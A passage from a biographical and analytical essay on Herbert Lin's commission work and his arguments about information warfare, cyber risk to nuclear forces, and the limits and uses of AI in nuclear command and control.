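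Tom Donilon, a former national security adviser, chaired the commission, with Sam Palmisano, a former head of IBM, as his deputy. The other members included Keith Alexander, who had led the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, and Joe Sullivan from the 2014 training camp, who had since moved to Uber.

The Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity's *Report on Securing and Growing the Digital Economy* (2016) contained 16 recommendations, divided into 53 proposed actions. The commission wanted work on most of them to start within two years. Among other things, it proposed that:

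- government and industry work together against botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that attackers use to overwhelm websites
- NIST and industry agree on security standards for everyday devices that connect to the internet
- an independent organisation design a security label for technology products, like the nutrition label on food
- all federal agencies use the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing risk that NIST had published in 2014
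- Congress put cybersecurity and the protection of infrastructure under a single agency
- the country train 100,000 new cybersecurity workers by 2020, and another 50,000 through apprenticeships

The commission preferred incentives to regulation, which it would consider only for serious risks that the market could not handle. That position was hard to defend given its own findings that companies were under pressure to release products quickly, often compromising security, and that consumer demand was not yet strong enough to make them improve. The label was partly meant to address this, because buyers can choose a safer product only if they can recognise one. The commission also wanted regulators to write rules if manufacturers of connected devices did not promptly adopt good practices.

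The law firm Venable wrote in *Presidential Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity Releases Final Report* (2016) that the commission had not really offered new ideas but had summarised existing ones very well. In Lin's terms, much of the commission's report dealt with Category C problems. The commission had found that many organisations still failed to take basic precautions, which required no new discovery.

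The members of the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity presented their recommendations as a consensus, so it is hard to trace any of them to Lin. On 6 December, four days after the report's release, he published a personal commentary, *Regarding the Report of the Presidential Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity* (2016), on Lawfare. He was due to speak about the report at Stanford the next day, according to CISAC's *Cybersecurity reform urgent, panel warns*. A week later he and another commissioner, Steven Chabinsky, discussed it publicly at the Atlantic Council, a policy institute in Washington.

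The commission wrote the report for whoever won the 2016 election. Donald Trump won, and his executive order of May 2017 adopted a good deal of it. The digital rights group Access Now disliked the order but said in *Even with executive order, U.S. President Trump continues to trip over cybersecurity* (2017) that it drew largely on the commission's work. The order required federal agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework and told officials to study botnets and the training of cybersecurity workers. Access Now complained that the order did not deal with insecure household devices or data breaches, and that it gave the military a prominent role in protecting civilian infrastructure.

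Kiersten Todt, the commission's former executive director, told the Washington Examiner in December 2017 that its work had helped define the order's section on botnets. She had an interest in saying so, but Access Now, a critic of the administration, had seen the same connection. By mid-2018, according to the White House, agencies had finished all the reports Trump had ordered. The finished reports are evidence of activity more than of better security, and the commission had warned that counting actions can create an illusion of progress.

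In 2018 Congress also created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which closely resembles the single agency the commission had proposed. The commission had mostly collected ideas already in circulation, so its report may have added support for the agency without being the reason for it.

### The Doomsday Clock

From 2016 to 2025 Lin served on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. The board sets the Doomsday Clock, whose time before midnight represents how close the members think humanity is to destroying itself. They consider nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies. The clock stood at three minutes to midnight in January 2016, and the board set it at 89 seconds in January 2025.

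The setting is the board's collective judgement rather than the result of a formula, so the change shows the board's growing alarm but doesn't measure risk. It also doesn't show what Lin argued for in the board's discussions. His articles for the magazine are better evidence of his own concerns. In 2019 and 2020 he wrote about information warfare and about false information during the COVID-19 pandemic.

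### The Aspen commission

Lin pursued the same concerns as a member of the Commission on Information Disorder, which the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, set up in 2021. "Information disorder" covers disinformation, which people create or spread to mislead, and misinformation, which may be false by mistake. Aspen Institute's *Meet the Commissioners* lists him among the 13 commissioners who served alongside three co-chairs. The commission also had a separate group of technical advisers. The other commissioners included Prince Harry and the former congressman Will Hurd. One co-chair, Chris Krebs, had been the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

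When the Aspen disinformation commission began, Lin told Charlie Mitchell of Inside Cybersecurity that it would wrestle with the problem of incentives (Mitchell, 2021). He distinguished its task from ordinary cybersecurity, which protects computers, and said that defending against information disorder was more about protecting the human mind.

The Aspen Institute's *Commission on Information Disorder Final Report* (2021) made 15 recommendations after six months of discussions and expert briefings. They included more access to data for researchers, disclosure of widely seen posts and advertisements, and investment in local news. The commission also wanted to hold "superspreaders" of false information to account and to amend Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It aimed to reduce the worst harms, such as those to public health and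 elections, rather than eliminate false information, which it considered impossible and even undesirable in a free society.

The three co-chairs wrote the report. Commissioners helped draft the recommendations in working groups but did not have to endorse all of them, so the report does not show what Lin thought of any particular proposal. After its release he added his own statement on a further priority, which suggests that the final recommendations left out something he cared about.

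### The Stanford Emerging Technology Review

Since at least 2023 Lin has directed a much broader project, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. It began when Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution, invited professors from across the university to a series of lunches and then to dinner at her house. In an interview for Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* (2023), Lin argued that materials science deserves attention as well as AI. The field "doesn't get the sexy headlines", he said, but it makes possible the chips that AI companies depend on.

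The review gives policymakers an introduction to fields they have to make decisions about but may not understand. The latest edition, Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), covers ten:

- artificial intelligence
- biotechnology and synthetic biology
- cryptography and computer security
- energy
- materials science
- neuroscience
- quantum technologies
- robotics
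- semiconductors
- space

Each chapter explains how a field works, what has changed recently and which policy questions it raises. Two further chapters look for patterns across all ten fields and discuss what they mean for areas such as national security and health. One recurring theme is that successful innovation takes more than a scientific breakthrough. Gutenberg invented the printing press in 1452, but successful newspapers did not appear for another 150 years or more. The Dutch made them profitable by using less paper, without any advance in the press. Another theme is "frontier bias", the habit of concentrating on the newest technology and overlooking valuable uses of older ones.

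The chapter on semiconductors concludes that restricting China's access to technology helps limit Chinese capabilities in the short term, but will probably push China to become less dependent on the West and so less vulnerable to Western pressure. Lin had encountered a similar concern with the 1996 cryptography committee, which feared that strict export controls would let foreign suppliers take over the market.

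The review favours breadth over depth and describes itself as an introductory course. This makes it useful to a congressional aide with no technical background, but it cannot replace detailed advice on a particular decision. The review also argues for sustained public spending on research and says that universities are central to it. Those recommendations may well be sound, but Stanford, which produces the review, would benefit from them.

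Rice chairs the project with Zegart and Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review website also lists the economist John Taylor as a co-chair, although the title page of the 2026 edition does not. Both list Lin as director and editor in chief, and Martin Giles as managing editor. In May 2026 the Boston Global Forum, which was giving Lin an award, also credited him with the chapter on themes that cut across the ten fields.

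More than a hundred Stanford scientists, engineers and policy experts contributed research, according to the Hoover Institution. The institution launched the 2026 edition at the US Capitol on 28 January with Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican.

As of late 2026, Lin still directs the review. He remains a senior research scholar at CISAC and is the Hank J. Holland Fellow in Cyber Policy and Security at Hoover. The Columbia post appears in an older Hoover Institution profile but not in his current Stanford biography.

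## Nuclear weapons, information warfare and AI: his arguments since 2018

Much of Lin's recent work is about bad information and the decisions people make with it. He first wrote about citizens and soldiers whom foreign propagandists try to mislead, and later about leaders who might use nuclear weapons because of a computer error or a false report.

### Information warfare

Lin worked on information warfare with the political scientist Jackie Kerr. In 2019 he published "The existential threat from cyber-enabled information warfare" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and on 30 April 2021 he presented the argument to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, where he had worked in the late 1980s. In his written testimony, *Technology and Information Warfare*, he defined information warfare as giving people information chosen to change what they feel, believe or do, for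 the benefit of whoever supplies it. He found the word "warfare" misleading because the laws of war do not cover such campaigns and because the word suggests that the Defense Department should lead the response.

American free-speech law relies on a marketplace of ideas, in which people compare what they hear and the better ideas win. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, provided there is time for discussion. Lin argued that there often isn't time, because people receive far more information than they can compare and judge most of it quickly and by intuition, however educated they are. They also tend to reject facts that threaten a group they belong to. Companies that depend on advertising need to hold people's attention, and material that appeals to quick, intuitive thinking does this well. Lin cited a study of Twitter that found false news spread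 faster and more widely than true news.

Foreign and domestic falsehoods are also hard to separate. About 20 percent of Facebook posts about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, came from abroad in 2020 and early 2021. The Constitution may protect the rest. Lin concluded that endless political conflict, encouraged by foreign adversaries, threatens American democracy as much as any military danger. He offers evidence of how falsehoods travel and who spreads them, but much less of how many people change their minds. Calling the threat "existential" therefore depends on a forecast of where the trend will lead.

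Lin told the subcommittee that the Defense Department was poorly placed to help. Its rules bar it from information operations aimed at Americans, and its culture values physical combat. During the campaign against Islamic State, a brigadier general or someone more junior could approve an air strike, but an information operation needed approval from at least a major general. Two days before the hearing, Lin searched the federal jobs website for "cyber command" and found 87 openings, none of which called for expertise in psychology.

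He proposed a permanent unit in which Cyber Command would deliver messages and Special Operations Command, with its long experience influencing foreign audiences, would help devise them. He accepted that this would do nothing to protect Americans. To help protect them, he wanted the department to teach service members and their families to recognise hostile campaigns, and to support civics education. These were small measures against a threat to civilisation, but most of the speech that worried him was lawful, and the military had clear authority only over its own people. He left open whether the United States should ever use deception itself. The idea made him "very uneasy", but he doubted that truths, which spread slowly, could compete.

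### Hacking and the nuclear enterprise

Lin's book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* also appeared in 2021. A related article, *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, dealt with the modernisation of American nuclear forces. According to its abstract, on Texas National Security Review's author page *Herbert S. Lin*, dependence on modern information technology could make deterrence fail or lead to nuclear war.

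Either could begin well outside command and control. The nuclear enterprise also includes the warheads, the missiles, and the submarines and aircraft that carry them, all of which depend on computers. Sabotaging a missile's guidance program could disable the missile even if the president's communications worked. An adversary who knew this might be more willing to attack.

Modernisation also involves a trade-off between functionality and security. Commanders want new systems to do more, but each added function needs more software and often more connections, which give an intruder more weaknesses to look for. Lin's 1985 argument about missile defence also started from complexity, but it was mainly about errors that programmers had missed, not about an enemy searching for them.

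In one scenario from the book, which Lin returned to in 2025, two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one attacks the satellites that find targets for the other's conventional weapons. Those satellites also support the victim's nuclear forces. The attacker may only want to weaken a conventional offensive, but the victim may think the attacker is trying to blind it before a nuclear strike, and escalate before it loses the ability to retaliate. Making the victim's nuclear command system more secure would not have prevented this crisis, because nobody broke into it.

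### What machine learning adds

In February 2025 Lin used the Perplexity chatbot to search for recent work on AI and nuclear weapons. It returned several hundred results, most of them negative about combining the two. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (June 2025), he wrote that the fears had some basis but covered only a small part of the subject. Machine learning, in which a computer picks up patterns from data instead of following explicit instructions, is still a way of programming computers. AI could therefore be used anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that computers already are. Lin was interested in the uses that fall between letting ChatGPT launch missiles, which nobody seriously proposes, and using autocomplete in a report about them, which nobody objects to.

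He identified several features of machine learning that create risk. A system stores what it has learned as a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot read as rules, so they cannot follow how it reached a conclusion. Its statistical methods find correlations, which may not reveal causes. Poor training data produces poor answers, and users will notice only if they can check the answers against the facts.

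An AI system also cannot supply facts that its inputs lack. In November 1979 a training tape somehow ended up in a working American warning computer and set off a false alarm. Because the tape imitated the sensor data of a real attack, Lin argued, an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have believed it. Recognising the mistake took knowledge from outside the system. An AI might have made the same check if it had an independent source of information, but not from the tape alone.

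Lin also made the broader claim, in writing, that machine learning only reorganises what people already know. Reorganising knowledge can still produce new answers. A mathematical proof uses only what mathematicians already accept, yet it can settle a question that nobody could answer before. The point about the tape does not depend on the broader claim, because skilled reasoning cannot replace an observation that nobody made.

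He thought AI might help with predictive maintenance (replacing parts shortly before they fail), plan cruise missile routes in peacetime, combine sensor data to spot approaching aircraft, or suggest options to commanders. But an adversary could use AI to find submarines that now survive by hiding, which would make a first strike more tempting. An AI with authority to attack satellites could start the crisis in his earlier scenario.

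### Five principles

Lin's first principle is that humans remain the most important part of nuclear command and control. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the idea in November 2024. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly committed to this.

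Lin welcomed these promises but thought they left too much open. In his example, an automated system reads satellite and radar data, decides what is happening and gives the president a confident recommendation. The president still makes the decision, but knows only what the system has provided. People also tend to defer to computers, which psychologists call automation bias. Lin preferred phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they at least make governments discuss what the human is there to do. He did not define the phrase, so a government could easily claim to comply. His example suggests a more practical test of whether the leader has a source of information apart from the AI and enough time to consult it.

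The second principle is to judge AI together with a country's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, doctrine and command arrangements. An enemy can target missiles in fixed silos, so a government may plan to launch them on warning, before incoming warheads arrive. A false alarm could then start a war. AI might resolve conflicting signals faster or create new false alarms, but either effect matters less to a country without missiles in silos.

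Third, Lin thought states were very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in nuclear forces. Satellites can detect the construction of submarines and silos but not what a country's computers are doing, and a determined government could disguise its code from inspectors. He had called software a poor basis for a treaty as early as 1986.

A government has more power over its own AI. Under the fourth principle, a nuclear application is less risky if it meets one or more of these conditions:

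- mistakes have minor consequences
- businesses are already pursuing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can check the output against known facts
- the rest of the system still works if they switch the AI off
- an independent safeguard can limit the damage from a failure

By the criteria on this list, AI is well suited to predictive maintenance but poorly suited to judging whether an enemy intends to attack, because there may be no way to check its answer in time.

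The fifth principle is that AI can strengthen human control. The Defense Department continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug misuse or security violations, and AI could flag cases for a human to review. It could also help guards identify people at a gate, for instance by how they walk. In 2026 Lin described a recognition system, trained partly on gait, that failed to detect marines who hid under cardboard boxes or turned somersaults. Guards at a gate can refuse anyone the system does not recognise, but a perimeter alarm that ignores unfamiliar movement lets an intruder through.

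### A country's own AI and its adversary's

On 5 November 2025 Lin spoke to Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. In his slides, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he distinguished the operational risk of a state's own use of AI from the effects of an adversary's use. An adversary could use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems, feed false information to leaders, or make nuclear forces easier to destroy. A state's own careful choices reduce only the operational risk, which was the subject of the talk.

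Lin applied his six conditions to five functions of nuclear command and control: keeping weapons safe and under control (force management), watching for threats (situation monitoring), preparing operations (planning), deciding whether to use or move the weapons (decision-making), and turning a decision into authenticated orders (force direction).

| Condition | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
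|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Commercial equivalent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
| Time for human review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Output open to checking | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| AI separable from the system | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Safeguard against the worst failures | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |

He gave force management a score of six, planning five, situation monitoring about four, force direction two and decision-making one. He called this a "strawman", a rough version for others to criticise. The totals deserve criticism because they count the six conditions equally, though he had written in his article that no common scale can measure them. Situation monitoring also scores fairly well even though it covers the 1979 false alarm, and there may be very little time for human review if missiles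 are already on their way.

Lin also gave an example of how AI outside nuclear forces could cause a nuclear problem. In February 2008 an American warship shot at a satellite with an SM-3, a missile-defence interceptor, after engineers had changed its software and added instruments. Lockheed Martin is now adding AI to Aegis, the combat system that fires these missiles. A Chinese early-warning satellite might detect an ordinary launch directed by AI, and Chinese officers might take it for an attack on their satellites. The promises to keep a human in the loop do not cover anti-satellite weapons.

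In the talk, Lin was less pessimistic about arms control. He said states could still share their concerns and promise in principle to keep humans in charge. They could also ban anti-satellite weapons or submarine-launched missiles on low, fast trajectories, which would give leaders more time and so less reason to rely on AI.

### Optimism, stability and false information

In February 2026 Lin published *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, which examines why the American military so often expects too much of new weapons. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun, then cancelled it in 2021 because of problems such as barrel wear and power demand. Lin also returned to the Strategic Defense Initiative, whose director, General James Abrahamson, had said "we can do just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it". The programme spent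 tens of billions of dollars but produced no defensive weapon that entered service.

Lin blamed a mixture of psychology, culture and money. People ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't. Military culture prizes a "can-do" attitude, which makes doubts sound like defeatism. A programme manager who admits to problems may lose funding to a rival, so managers tend to write hopeful reports whether or not they believe them. Officials also forget that adversaries respond. In the early 1970s the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, expecting a lasting lead. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles, and each side could then destroy many of the other's warheads with a few of its own.

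AI has a mixed record in the article. The Air Force uses it to predict failures in more than 3,000 aircraft, and it helps infrared satellites detect missile launches earlier. But one experimental program, trained to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle, was tested on finding several from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time and reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. This was only one program, and newer ones may do much better. Still, the result shows why a system's stated confidence is a poor guide in unfamiliar conditions, which would include nearly all those in a nuclear war.

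Lin thought people overestimate technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He did not claim that pessimists are usually right; satellite navigation faced serious doubts in the 1970s and is now essential to the military. He chose his examples and did not measure how often military programmes fail, so the article explains over-optimism better than it shows how common it is. He recommended independent reviews, spending in stages as results arrive, and more experiments by local units. Such experiments almost certainly receive less than 1 percent of a $384.3 billion budget for buying and developing equipment.

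The article appeared in a set of essays on strategic stability, the condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational reason to escalate to nuclear weapons. In their *Introduction* to the essays, Lin and Harold Trinkunas, CISAC's deputy director, argued that new technologies can weaken this stability by threatening nuclear forces with non-nuclear means, spreading to more countries and giving leaders less time to think (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026). They also discussed AI's possible benefits. It could help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis, and defenders could hide their forces by deceiving an enemy's AI.

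Their proposed safeguards went beyond Lin's 2025 article, in which he had declined to say whether the United States should scrap its silo missiles. Trinkunas and Lin observed that moving deterrence to submarines and aircraft would let the United States wait until nuclear strikes had verifiably hit before retaliating. They also suggested keeping older, hardwired warning systems with human operators, which they said had worked well throughout the Cold War. That assessment is generous, since they also describe how a bear at a Minnesota base set off alerts during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and how the wrong alarm sounded at a Wisconsin airfield, signaling war. An officer there caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off, so the episode is clearer support for keeping people involved than for keeping the old equipment.

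In March 2026 Lin combined his work on propaganda and nuclear weapons in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. He argued that large language models let people with little expertise produce misleading text, images and video in enormous quantities. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026) describes how this could affect a crisis. Analysts have to treat plausible reports as possibly true, so a flood of false ones takes up their time and leaves leaders with less time. A fake report of a very unlikely event could then lead to a disastrous decision.

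Lin described three hypothetical scenarios in which AI helps a crisis escalate by shaping what leaders perceive, contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals between nuclear-armed states. In an *Introduction* (2026) to the issue of the *Bulletin* that carried the article, the editor Dan Drollette defended their plausibility by citing Russia's false claim in October 2022 that Ukraine planned to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb". That episode shows that governments use false nuclear claims to intimidate each other, but it ended without nuclear use and is weak evidence of how much AI adds to the danger.

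Lin discussed military optimism again in June 2026, on the Texas National Security Review podcast *New Tech, Old Traps*. He argued that large programmes are prone to bias because nobody fully understands their details. He said advocates of a new technology can also gloss over its difficulties because nobody has it yet.

### Supporters of AI and of tighter limits

Other writers see more promise in AI as an adviser. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI's main effect will be to help people think differently about escalation and bargaining. In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, former State Department official Christopher Ford expects leaders to use AI increasingly in nuclear decisions, though he also discusses the risks. Lin's conditions support some of these uses. Officials who use AI to explore imaginary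 crises in peacetime have time to question its answers, and a mistake does little harm. In a real crisis, they would be using the same tool to estimate an enemy's intentions under time pressure, with no way to check its answer.

His view of AI for missile warning is less clear. In November 2025 he listed warning among the areas where AI would bring little benefit because of physical limits. Three months later he counted earlier detection by satellite as a success. Both can be true, because AI may detect a faint launch sooner but cannot lengthen the missile's flight time. A little extra time could still matter a good deal to a leader with only minutes to decide.

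Supporters of tighter limits met at the University of Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025. The *Bulletin*, on whose board Lin then sat, hosted the meeting with several partners. The panels were off the record, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). The University of Chicago reported that a group including 13 Nobel laureates and 40 nuclear experts signed the final declaration. In a passage quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the signatories ask nuclear-armed states to allow more time for decisions and to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force.

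More time would directly satisfy one of Lin's conditions. A second person helps less if both people rely on the same AI-generated picture of the situation. Lin found the same weakness in promises to keep a human in the loop. The second person would need separate information as well as a vote.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball warned in 2026 of a more dangerous era unless states accept new restraints. Lin's doubts about verification are a serious obstacle to any treaty on nuclear AI, but some promises can still be useful without it. The understanding between Biden and Xi is also unverifiable, and Lin called such statements useful. Trinkunas and Lin overstated that understanding when they wrote that the two countries had agreed to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. The statement Lin quoted in 2025 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

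The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI throughout the nuclear enterprise, and beyond it, may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. This concern is harder for Lin's approach to address, because he wanted officials to assess AI one function at a time. A maintenance program, a sensor program and a planning program might each pass his test, yet together supply most of what a president sees in a crisis. Under his second principle, officials should consider the whole posture, but his checklist includes no way to add up small risks that depend on one another.
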